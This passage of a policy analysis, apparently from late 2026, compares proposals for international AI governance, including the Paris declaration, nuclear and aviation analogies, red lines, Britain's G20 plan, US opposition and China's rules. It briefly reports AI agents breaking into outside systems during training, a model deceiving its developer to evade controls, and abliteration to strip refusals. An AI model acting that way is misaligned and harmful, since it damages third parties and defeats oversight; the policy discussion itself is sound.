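The Canadian and Dutch governments published different lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil-society signatories, and says that the statement is open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It lists nine companies, without Sakana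 AI, which was on the Canadian list: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The Canadian version names transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification". The addition makes little practical difference, since none of the three main commitments in the Dutch text specifies who would verify what.

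The signatories do make some promises, but they attach conditions to most of them:

| Subject | What the text contains | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | All agree to publish findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Safety standards | All commit to ensuring strict compliance throughout a model's life | National authorities establish or recognise the standards |
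| Disclosure | Developers commit to disclosing capabilities, limitations and known risks | No deadline, and no list of what to disclose |
| Outside evaluation | Developers commit to supporting it | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate" |
| Shutdown | Developers commit to mechanisms that stop a model, including in training and internal use | Only operations "within their control" |
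| Incident reports | All commit to sharing information, and see value in stronger reporting | They will explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| Liability | Governments recognise a need for clear law on large-scale damage | No promise to pass one |
| Whistleblowers | Governments commit to offering secure, confidential channels | Concerns must be about systemic risks and have reasonable grounds |

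The clause on outside evaluation is the weakest of the commitments. A signatory that refused to give METR access to a new model could say that evaluation was not appropriate, was disproportionate to the risk, or did not fit "existing practices and arrangements", which the same clause also protects. Anthropic already gives METR employee-like access and would not have to do more under the declaration, but a company that gives evaluators much less could continue to do so. The September declaration called for more but did not oblige anyone to provide it.

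The promise of "strict compliance" depends on standards from "competent national authorities". It adds no obligation where an authority has already made a standard compulsory, as in the EU, or where no authority has set one. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American companies, and the US government did not sign, so it is unclear which authority they mean for their work in the United States.

The word "recognized" may still be useful, because a government could recognise an existing test method without passing a law, and every company that signed the declaration would then have promised to follow it. Britain could try this with the standards its AI Security Institute is writing. Companies might object that the institute isn't a "competent national authority", a term the declaration doesn't define.

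The shutdown clause is the most concrete in the declaration, and it covers training and internal use, where the incidents of 2026 began. An outside evaluator could check compliance by asking a company to start an isolated run and timing how long staff took to stop it. But a company able to stop a run might not do so when needed, and the declaration does not say what should trigger a shutdown.

The phrase "within their control" also leaves out copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards, for instance by abliteration, which edits a model so that it stops refusing requests.

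The governments made a clear promise on whistleblowers a month after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. It might not have helped Korbak, because a government channel protects employees who report to the government, and his dispute with the company was over what he told METR, a private organisation. Developers separately recognised the importance of internal reporting lines that protect their researchers, but did not commit to any particular protection.

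According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the discussions. Only five of the nine governments that signed it had also signed the September declaration at launch. Germany, Singapore and Australia had signed the September declaration but are not on the Paris list.

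Stanciuc also reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, criticised the declaration as weak because it sets no shared limit on risk and no penalties. Both points are right, but CeSIA helps to run a campaign for international red lines, so it was likely to judge the text by whether it had any. Companies were also unlikely to agree to penalties against themselves. A fairer test is whether governments turn the better clauses, especially those on shutdown and whistleblowers, into national law.

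The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. It called for "appropriate evaluation metrics" and "tools for safety testing", according to BusinessLIVE (2023). Later texts have been more specific, and the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have stopped signing them.

### The nuclear comparison

People who want an international AI institution often compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Under the 1970 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal it and compare the amounts with the records. If the agency's board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it can report the country to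 the UN Security Council.

An AI institution could copy some of this, with declared computing sites in place of nuclear material. The nuclear treaty also offers members help with peaceful uses of the technology, and the September signatories similarly want to avoid widening the gap in access to AI. Governments with no frontier developers would have a reason to join an AI institution if membership gave them expertise and test results.

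The comparison fails first over what inspectors would measure. The IAEA treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. Plutonium is difficult to make, but a thief can copy a model's parameters onto a few storage drives and leave the original in place. Counting chips comes closer to measuring plutonium, but the computing needed to reach a given ability keeps falling, while physics sets a minimum for the plutonium in a bomb.

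A more basic problem is which countries would accept inspection. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and does not require them to open all their sites, so the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly inspects other countries. An AI agency built the same way would inspect Kenya and Norway but exempt the United States and China. To be useful, it would have to start with the United States and China, which have the most to hide and the most power to refuse inspection.

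Enforcement has also been slow. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb. An AI agency that relied on the Council would face the same delay, and a veto if the accused country was a permanent member.

Setting up the agency quickly would be difficult. President Eisenhower proposed a nuclear agency in December 1953, and the IAEA came into being about three and a half years later, in July 1957. At the rate Narayan cited, the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete would grow nearly 400-fold in that time.

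A less famous nuclear treaty may be a better model. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments negotiated a convention that requires a state to notify others promptly of a nuclear accident that could affect them. They adopted it that September, and it took effect in October. It required no inspections and no agreement on how safe a reactor should be. An equivalent for AI could require a government to warn others when an agent from one of its companies got into systems abroad. Governments would still need to make companies report to them and agree on which incidents count, but both are much easier than agreeing on a pass mark.

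### The aviation comparison

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is closer to the first function in the September proposal, which is setting standards. It is a UN agency with 193 member states, created by a treaty signed in Chicago in 1944. Its council adopts detailed standards on subjects such as pilot licences and aircraft maintenance. National authorities apply them, and ICAO audits the authorities. A state that can't or won't meet a standard must tell ICAO how its rules differ.

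ICAO cannot fine an airline or ground a plane. Other countries enforce its standards, which they can do because an airline needs their permission to land. In May 2021, the United States found that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet ICAO standards, and Mexican airlines could not add new flights to the United States until September 2023. The restriction gave Mexico a strong reason to fix its aviation oversight.

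Governments could apply the same idea to AI. A country could bar businesses from using a model unless an authority that met the common standard had overseen its testing. A group of countries with large markets could do this without waiting for the United States or China to join, and American companies would have to choose between accepting the oversight and losing those customers.

Controlling market access doesn't work for open-weight models because people can download them anywhere, whereas an aircraft has to enter a country's airspace to carry passengers there. It also does nothing to stop an agent that escapes during a test in another country, because the agent doesn't depend on having customers.

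Aviation standards also rest on decades of crash investigations, and an airliner's design may stay in service for 30 years. Frontier models change far too quickly for the same approach, so an AI organisation would probably have to certify how a company tests and supervises its models, with shorter checks on each model.

The Chicago treaty on civil aviation excludes military, customs and police aircraft. That exclusion works fairly well because a fighter jet is a different machine from an airliner, but an army and a bank can use the same AI model. If an AI agreement exempted military use, a developer might describe a risky training run as defence work, but the major powers would probably refuse to sign an agreement without that exemption.

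### Red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025, a civil-society campaign had already asked governments for international "red lines" on AI, a simpler request than a testing institution. A red line is an absolute prohibition, such as a ban on letting an AI system decide to launch a nuclear weapon. More than 200 people signed the call, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The signatories included senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not the heads of those companies.

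The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026 on operational red lines with robust enforcement. It did not specify the lines, and its organisers, CeSIA and The Future Society, offered examples but left the choice to scientists and diplomats. The organisers proposed three layers of enforcement: a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems, and a technical body modelled on the IAEA.

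The campaign argues that prohibitions are the least that states should be able to agree on, because even rivals want to avoid a disaster that crosses borders. This is more persuasive for prohibited uses than for prohibited abilities. Two governments can agree, without testing any models, that only humans may launch nuclear weapons, as the United States and China did in 2024. Another of the campaign's examples would prohibit the uncontrolled release of cyber agents that find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. To apply that rule, somebody would have to measure how quickly a model finds flaws and how quickly thousands of organisations install patches, so a red line of this kind needs an agreed test just as much as a capability threshold does.

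The campaign's historical examples have also had mixed results. Inspectors have had great success with chemical weapons, overseeing the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stocks. The campaign also cites the convention against biological weapons, but that has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Another of its examples, the 2005 UN declaration on human cloning, was a non-binding resolution that passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

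The landmine treaty shows that a coalition of smaller countries can make binding rules without the great powers. Its members benefited from complying because they cleared mines from their own land. Countries that do no dangerous AI training would gain much less from agreeing to ban it among themselves, unless they also limited what foreign companies may sell to them.

With less than four weeks of the year left, governments have not agreed on enforceable red lines and will almost certainly miss the deadline. The campaign's timetable was always more modest than its headline demand. For the end of 2026, it suggested either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them. Neither declaration signed this autumn invites or launches negotiations. The September leaders proposed exploring an institution, and the Paris signatories proposed a framework for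 cooperation.

The campaign has narrowed the subject somewhat. Its organisers held six workshops in five countries over six months, and they report that the same six areas came up each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. These areas are still far from being a list of specific prohibitions. The shutdown clause in Paris is probably the closest anyone has come to signing one of the suggested red lines. The campaign would ban systems that nobody can immediately stop once humans lose control, and the nine companies have at least promised to build the means of stopping theirs.

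### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain hopes to do better in 2027, when it leads the G20. Burnham told the General Assembly on 22 September that he wanted a single set of global principles and standards. Hours earlier, President Trump had told the same audience that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). Burnham has since named the intended agreement the "Manchester Compact", and the Prime Minister's Office says he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

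The G20 has an advantage over the groups that signed in September and November because the United States, China and India are all members. But it has no power to make law and its leaders issue declarations, so a Manchester Compact would be a political declaration unless members wrote it into a treaty or their own laws. Eight of the 19 member countries were among the first signatories in September or the nine governments on the Paris list. The other eleven include the United States, China, India and Russia, and any of them could block or weaken the text because the leaders work by consensus.

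Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, disagreements inside Britain and a tight schedule. The choice of forum is also a difficulty. China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), but the G20 is not part of the UN. Britain is also developing an AI defence partnership with the United States, which gives Burnham a chance to be heard in Washington but also a reason not to press too hard.

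He could realistically follow the model of the Basel bank rules. The leaders would endorse a short set of principles, a technical group would turn them into test methods and reporting rules, and each country would adopt those in its own law. Britain already has a technical institute that could do the drafting, which would help. But G20 leaders backed the bank rules after a crisis that had cost all of them a great deal of money, and AI incidents so far have not caused comparable losses.

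The British government wants an international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting makes sense for a pass mark, since British companies would otherwise have to meet one threshold now and perhaps a different one in 2028. There is much less reason to wait on rules for access and incident reports. Burnham is asking developers to be transparent and to work with the AI Security Institute, and a law could require both whatever the G20 decides.

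Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill comes close to such a law. It would make essential services such as hospitals and energy companies report serious attacks within 24 hours, and fine those that don't comply. The duty would fall on the organisation attacked. If an AI agent broke into a hospital, the hospital would have to report it, but requiring the agent's developer to do the same would take a separate rule. Britain could pass one before the G20 meets in Manchester and then ask the other members to copy it.

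## Why the United States rejects global rules

Burnham's Manchester Compact would need US consent, but President Trump opposes global control of AI. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, quotes Trump telling the General Assembly on 22 September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology. Stan (2026), in *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’*, adds that Trump presented AI as a race, saying that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", and claimed a large lead over China. The administration now calls all AI "super intelligence" because Trump thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake.

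Kratsios made the case to the Security Council the next day, warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the official American text quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* reports that he said the United States was already taking steps to keep progress safe and responsible. He said the American people's representatives would make laws for Americans, and other governments should do the same for their own people.

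The United States held this position before the Hugging Face break-in. *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (AFP, 2026) reports that Kratsios used almost the same words at a summit in New Delhi in February. In that speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he recalled that Vice President JD Vance had gone to the previous summit, in Paris, to turn the conversation from safety to opportunity. The summer's incidents do not seem to have changed the policy.

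The administration's case rests on four premises:

- the United States leads in AI, and a pause would help its rivals
- rules should come from representatives who answer to the people they govern
- central control would hold back growth
- national measures are enough to deal with the dangers

Trump also argued that the people now warning about AI had earlier said global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Borenstein traces this claim to a 2018 UN report about the danger of warming passing 1.5 degrees Celsius, which is far less than everyone dying. Even if the climate scientists had been badly wrong, that would be very little evidence about whether a particular model can break into a hospital's computers, which testers can check directly.

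### The race with China

The argument about the race is strongest if the first country to build a sufficiently powerful system gains an irreversible military or economic advantage, because even a small delay could then matter enormously. An agreement to pause would also bind the United States more tightly than China. American journalists, courts and whistleblowers would probably expose a secret training run in the United States, while a Chinese one might stay secret for years.

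Suppose a pause cuts the chance that the United States wins such a race from 80% to 78%, and cuts the chance that people lose control of the winning system from 5% to 4%. The pause is then worthwhile only if losing control is more than twice as bad as losing the race. Somebody who fears Chinese domination above all may doubt that it is, while somebody who thinks loss of control could kill everyone will consider it far more than twice as bad. Much of the disagreement about pausing is about this comparison and about whether the race has an end point. If it doesn't, a country that loses six weeks can go on competing.

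Trump's claim of a large lead also weakens his case against a delay, because a country that is far ahead can slow down a little and stay ahead. Even if the lead is only six months, the low end of Amodei's range, a six-week delay would use up about a quarter of it. The administration could reply that nobody measures the lead very well, and that governments tend to extend temporary restrictions. Both points are reasonable, and they favour a short pause with a fixed review date over an open-ended one.

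The argument against pauses applies much less to tests. Altman and Amodei asked the Council mainly for common measurements, incident reports and ways to verify what models can do, none of which requires an American company to stop work. Testing does raise security concerns, because a good test of hacking ability may teach people something about hacking, and rivals can learn from detailed results what an American model can do. Governments could address much of this by agreeing on the method and keeping the tasks secret.

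### Who should make the rules

Kratsios's point about representatives deserves more attention than the phrase "globalist scheme". Americans can vote out a member of Congress who writes a bad AI law, but not an official of an international agency. The General Assembly gives every state one vote, including states that hold no free elections. A bad international rule may also last for years, because every country that agreed to it has to agree to change it.

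Altman wants more international cooperation than Trump does, but he partly agrees with him. He told the Council that accountable governments should shape the most important decisions. Russia, whose government does not face competitive elections, also wants controls set nationally. 尚 and 谭 report that it also called for any dialogue to stay between governments and proceed by consensus.

One objection to the administration's position is that a treaty would normally need the Senate's consent, so Americans' representatives would have a say. The administration's best answer is that a technical body would rewrite the tests every few months without the Senate's approval. That would be a real loss of control, but negotiators could avoid it by having each country adopt the updates in its own law, as countries do with the Basel bank rules.

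A harder objection is that American models also affect people who cannot vote in American elections. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database in June, Australia found out only months later, according to a headline in The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Kratsios would tell Australia to pass its own laws, but these would have little power over a training run in California. If people should have a say in the rules that protect them, Australians seem to have a claim to some say in how that training run is regulated.

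The premise also requires representatives to make some rules, but Congress has not passed a law that makes developers test frontier models. The federal measures of 2026 came from the president and the Commerce Department.

### The cost to growth

Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Trump promised not to "stifle growth" of AI, which he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. In New Delhi, Kratsios said "bureaucracies and centralised control" would be to blame if the world missed out on AI's benefits.

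If AI raises annual growth in a $30 trillion economy by half a percentage point, delaying that extra growth by a year would lower annual output by about $150 billion.

A 30-day delay would cost about a twelfth as much, though, and a test that runs while the company finishes its own checks may cause no delay. The administration seems to accept this, since its framework provides for government access up to 30 days before release. A month of testing by a method agreed with Britain and Japan would probably slow growth no more than a month of American testing.

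Common rules can save money, since a developer pays for fewer tests when countries recognise each other's results. Rejecting global rules also does not free American companies from foreign ones, because the EU can already fine them or order a model off its market. But governments might add a global test on top of their own. This would probably happen under a global agreement without mutual recognition, and American companies would be right to oppose such an agreement.

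Washington could instead get a single set of rules by writing them itself. *U.S. wants to push its view of AI cybersecurity standards* (Starks, 2026) reports that Alexandra Seymour, an official in the Office of the National Cyber Director, promised diplomacy to promote American AI cybersecurity standards and norms abroad. These standards could well be good, since most of the expertise is in the United States. But other countries would have little influence over later revisions, and some would hesitate to rely on standards that a future president could suddenly change.

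### Whether national measures are enough

Most of the leading developers are American, so Washington can regulate them without other countries' agreement. It can also act quickly, as it did in June, when the Commerce Department took two models off the market three days after Anthropic launched a model of the same generation for general use. The slow response to North Korea's nuclear programme suggests that no international agency could have done that.

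Trump has argued that the country needs no new AI-specific regulations, according to Reuters. After Amodei's September essay, Trump mentioned him by name in a post on his Truth Social network and called the existential threat a "hoax". In the post, which Roytburg quoted, Trump also said that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president, and claimed "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

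That power may be limited in a case like the July break-in. The main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally get into a computer without authorization, and no human directed the agents' individual steps. Prosecutors would have to show that somebody at OpenAI intended the intrusion, or find another charge. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, but lawsuits come after the damage, and nobody could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

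Existing US powers also stop at the border. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* asks how fiercely protecting sovereignty would save Americans from a pandemic that someone abroad caused with AI's help, a self-replicating cyberthreat, or a war with China caused by the AI race. The Commerce Department can make Anthropic withdraw a model, but it cannot recall the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to defend itself.

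The administration could answer that a treaty might not stop such harm either, because the countries most likely to cause it might refuse to sign or might cheat. It would rather rely on intelligence, sanctions and controls on chips. That objection is fair for a treaty without verification but weaker for sharing warnings, which helps even when the other side is untrustworthy.

The administration does work with other governments on some AI risks. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said in June that talks with allies were continuing on coordinated responses to certain national security threats. The US has also agreed to a channel with China for AI incidents. So the administration does not really believe that national measures are enough for everything. It prefers arrangements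 with chosen partners, which it can leave easily, to a permanent institution.

### What Washington does instead

While rejecting global rules, the administration has built up a set of measures at home:

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| June | An executive order calls for a framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release | Voluntary; the order disclaims any licensing requirement |
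| 12 June to 1 July | The Commerce Department makes Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models | Binding, under export controls |
| Launch of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI limits the initial release | A government request |
| 29 September | Companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump | Voluntary |
| 31 December | Six companies are due to have internal safety teams and outside auditors | Agreed under the Accord |
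| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls are due | Agreed under the Accord |

Thirty days is enough time to run automated tests of a model's hacking ability, have experts ask it some questions about biology, and warn the agencies whose software it can break into. It is too short for anything like the eight-week laboratory trial with novices. Like other checks at release, a 30-day review would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

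Export controls are an odd tool for this purpose. They let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company supplies certain goods or technology to foreigners. A model on the internet has foreign users from its first day. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. A company that cannot quickly sort its customers by nationality may have to withdraw a controlled product from everyone; Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days.

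OpenAI's case was milder. It limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) covers both episodes.

The Accord shifted the focus from single models to the companies. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report of December 2026, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to the year-end deadline. This shift could do more about the summer's problem than pre-release access to models, since a safety team and an auditor can examine how a company runs its training.

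The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so for January at least they will have to decide for themselves what counts as adequate. The companies also choose the auditors and presumably pay them. Financial auditing had the same weakness, and after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the auditors. The Accord would be considerably stronger with a similar board for AI auditors.

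Trump has also created a "Super Intelligence Force". Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the director of national intelligence leads the group, which includes Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Intelligence agencies know a lot about foreign hackers and can test a model against secret material. But they usually keep their findings secret, which will make it harder for others to learn from the tests.

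### Licensing without a licence

Although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement, Lawfare argues that the administration has ended up with a licensing system in practice.

The argument is convincing as a description of the companies' incentives. Suppose a developer loses five days of sales by giving the government early access, and risks a forced withdrawal of 19 days, as in June, by refusing. On sales alone, it does better to cooperate whenever it puts the chance of a withdrawal above 5/19, or about 26%. The risk of other penalties also makes a polite request from Washington hard to refuse. Roytburg recalls that the Pentagon had earlier taken the rare step of designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that the administration had stalled the release of the company's Mythos model.

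Still, the system lacks much of what licensing normally involves. No law requires every developer to apply, and the government has publicly forced a withdrawal only once. A small company might release a capable model without speaking to an official, so a dangerous model could go unreviewed.

A company might prefer a licensing law to the present arrangement. Such a law would normally state which tests a model has to pass, how long the agency may take and how to appeal, and a developer that met the conditions could release its model. Under the present arrangement, a developer can cooperate fully and still not know whether it has done enough. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary procedures for challenging an agency in court. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, an article in The Information from November 2026, reports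 that the administration was withholding the details of the voluntary framework.

It is reasonable to keep a test secret when it includes instructions for an attack. Secrecy is harder to defend for the basic rules, such as which models count, who decides and how long a review can last. Publishing those rules would not help hackers, but it would help outsiders tell whether the government had restricted a model because it was dangerous or because the president was angry with the company's chief executive. That is a reasonable concern, since Trump has threatened Amodei by name.

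The one strong argument for an informal system is speed. Frontier models change every few months, and a licensing law might take years to pass and be obsolete by the time it took effect. An official with broad discretion can respond to a new danger within days. But Congress could keep the emergency power and limit it. For example, it might let the Commerce Department suspend a model for 30 days, and require published reasons and a judge's approval for a longer suspension.

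### Opposition at home

Some members of Congress want stricter rules than the administration does. Days before Trump's address, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told senators that Congress had about a year to act, according to Stan. Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence altogether. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a less drastic bill. It would require developers to put their most advanced models through an Energy Department testing programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that don't comply. The bill is roughly a mandatory version of the voluntary June framework, and Congress has not passed it.

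The states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers, and requires a report to the state within 15 days of a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for such reports. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

These laws are fairly narrow. California counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so lawyers could dispute whether the July break-in qualified. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in in less than an hour.

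Five sponsors of the three states' laws seem to agree that the laws are not enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, on 3 September, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on the frontier laboratories to immediately set up a jointly negotiated "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", open to third-party verification. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. They did not intend the framework to replace state, federal or international action.

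Legislators who had already passed laws turned to the companies for help, but their proposal conflicts with antitrust law. Fifteen days later, four subscribers sued over an alleged slowdown pact. A state can sometimes shield companies from federal antitrust claims, but only if it clearly adopts the policy and actively supervises what the companies do, and a statement by five legislators does neither. If the legislators want companies to negotiate a common pace, they could write a supervised process into state law, though a federal court might not accept one state's permission for an agreement that affects the whole country.

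In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1, with almost every Republican voting against it. Common Dreams reports that Representative Michael Baumgartner later introduced a bill for a temporary moratorium on state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

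This is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's argument to the Council. State legislators in California, New York and Illinois also represent the American people, and they did what he says representatives should do. The administration replies that 50 different sets of rules would burden companies and that Congress should write a single set. That is a good argument, but it also supports common standards across countries, although the world has no elected body like Congress to settle disputes between them. The administration's argument would justify removing state laws only if Congress had a federal law to replace them.

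### Government control or international control

The administration objects to letting anyone outside the United States decide when an American company may release a model. It does not oppose government control of AI on principle, since it ordered Anthropic's models off the market. Nor does it object to common standards as such. It wants other countries to adopt American standards, and the government's testing centre works with nine other members of the International Network.

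That explains Kratsios's speech fairly well, but not the hostility to state laws or the secrecy about the framework. Both make more sense if the White House also wants to keep its discretion. A treaty, an act of Congress and a California statute would all limit what the president can decide case by case. The voluntary framework, the Accord and the occasional use of export controls let him be strict with one company and lenient with another.

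A more generous reading is that the administration distinguishes rare emergency measures from permanent regulation, just as governments ground a type of aircraft after a crash without wanting to run the airlines. The June withdrawal fits that reading, since it lasted less than three weeks. The outside auditors and minimum standards fit it less well, because they are meant to apply all the time.

Of the proposals made at the UN, the administration would almost certainly refuse an agency that could delay an American release or inspect an American laboratory. It might accept a shared method for running tests, particularly one its own experts helped write, and it has already accepted the idea of exchanging warnings about incidents.

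The minimum standards are due on 31 January. If the White House publishes them, other governments could compare them with the EU's code and the British institute's work, and might accept an American audit instead of requiring another. If it keeps them secret, foreign governments will have to rely on its assurance that American models are safe, and will have more reason to write their own rules.

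## What China and developing countries want

China signed neither the September declaration on frontier AI nor the Paris text, and a Chinese state newspaper attacked the American executives' call for a slowdown. But China's ambassador asked the Security Council for a global framework with compatible technical standards, nearly the opposite of what Kratsios wanted, and Chinese regulators have been planning for loss of control over AI since 2024. Many developing countries also want common rules, as long as they can afford the technology and take part in writing the standards.

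### China's case at the Council

Fu Cong objected to exclusive blocs partly on security grounds. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of his 23 September speech, he said that forcing countries to take sides would split technical standards and make systems incompatible, which would endanger everyone. He wanted governments to align their rules and standards and agree on a global framework soon, mainly through the UN and with a larger voice for developing countries. The News International also reports that China wanted technology companies to submit to public oversight, and that Fu warned against "digital hegemony".

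A common test method would fit this position well, but a common pass mark would fit less well because it could keep a Chinese model out of other countries, limiting the free choice of technology that Fu also asked for.

Fu has been fairly consistent. In December 2024, he told the Council that a small number of countries should not decide how the world governs AI, according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that on 24 November he warned the Council against defining national security too broadly and putting up technological barriers. He named no country, but American controls on chip exports fit the description.

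Both companies that asked the Council for common tests were American. Zhang (2026) wrote in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, on the day of the meeting, that two Chinese developers were also expected to brief the Council, but neither is among the four invited speakers whom 尚 and 谭 list. A Chinese developer might have given a first-hand account of how it tests a model before publishing the parameters, which none of the four speakers could give.

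The Chinese government also disliked Amodei's September essay. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* (Collins, 2026) quotes Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Collins attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Beijing, but it may not have been the ministry's wording, because a headline beside The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) attributes a similar phrase to the Global Times, the state newspaper.

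The phrase "Cold War tactic" makes little sense for the slowdown alone, since a pause by American companies would help Chinese ones catch up. It is more plausible for everything Anthropic asked for. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and Heck wanted to end sales of the most advanced chips to China. Officials in Beijing could easily see that as a plan to slow China down first so that American companies would then have time to be careful. Amodei also wanted agreements with authoritarian governments, but he put them last.

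### Safety rules inside China

In September 2024, China's internet regulator oversaw a safety framework which accepted that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A version published a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, the authorities released a third version with an updated classification of risks, according to Zhang.

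These frameworks are guidance, but some newer rules are more specific. The Straits Times describes guidelines from May 2026 under which developers of AI agents must improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026) reports that on 3 November China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. If "whole life cycle" includes training and internal testing, those standards would cover the stage when the summer's American incidents happened.

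China has not proposed evaluators with employee-like access. Its standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, which is weaker than requiring them.

On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), in which Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some Chinese readers understand "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", and others may see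 the essay as the journal's own view.

Qing's essay opposes a single regulatory template and would let each country choose rules that suit its circumstances, within safety limits that nobody may cross. It does not ask anyone to slow AI development. Because rival blocs are unlikely to agree on much soon, Qing would begin with less sensitive work, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. This might build some trust, but it would not necessarily teach governments anything about each other's frontier models.

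Qing's complaint about vulnerability reports is more useful for a testing standard. Countries disagree about which flaws to report, how serious a flaw must be and when to publish it. The essay says that in 2026 a flaw in a widely used open-source model harmed companies in dozens of countries, and that conflicting rules delayed the response. Governments could adopt a common reporting form without agreeing on pauses or pass marks.

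### What open release gives and takes away

China's guidelines on agents assume that the developer can step in when an agent misbehaves. The developer can do this if it runs the agent on its own servers. But if somebody in another country downloads the model and runs an agent on it, the developer cannot block the agent or even find out that it exists. China supports both human control and open release, and the two can therefore conflict.

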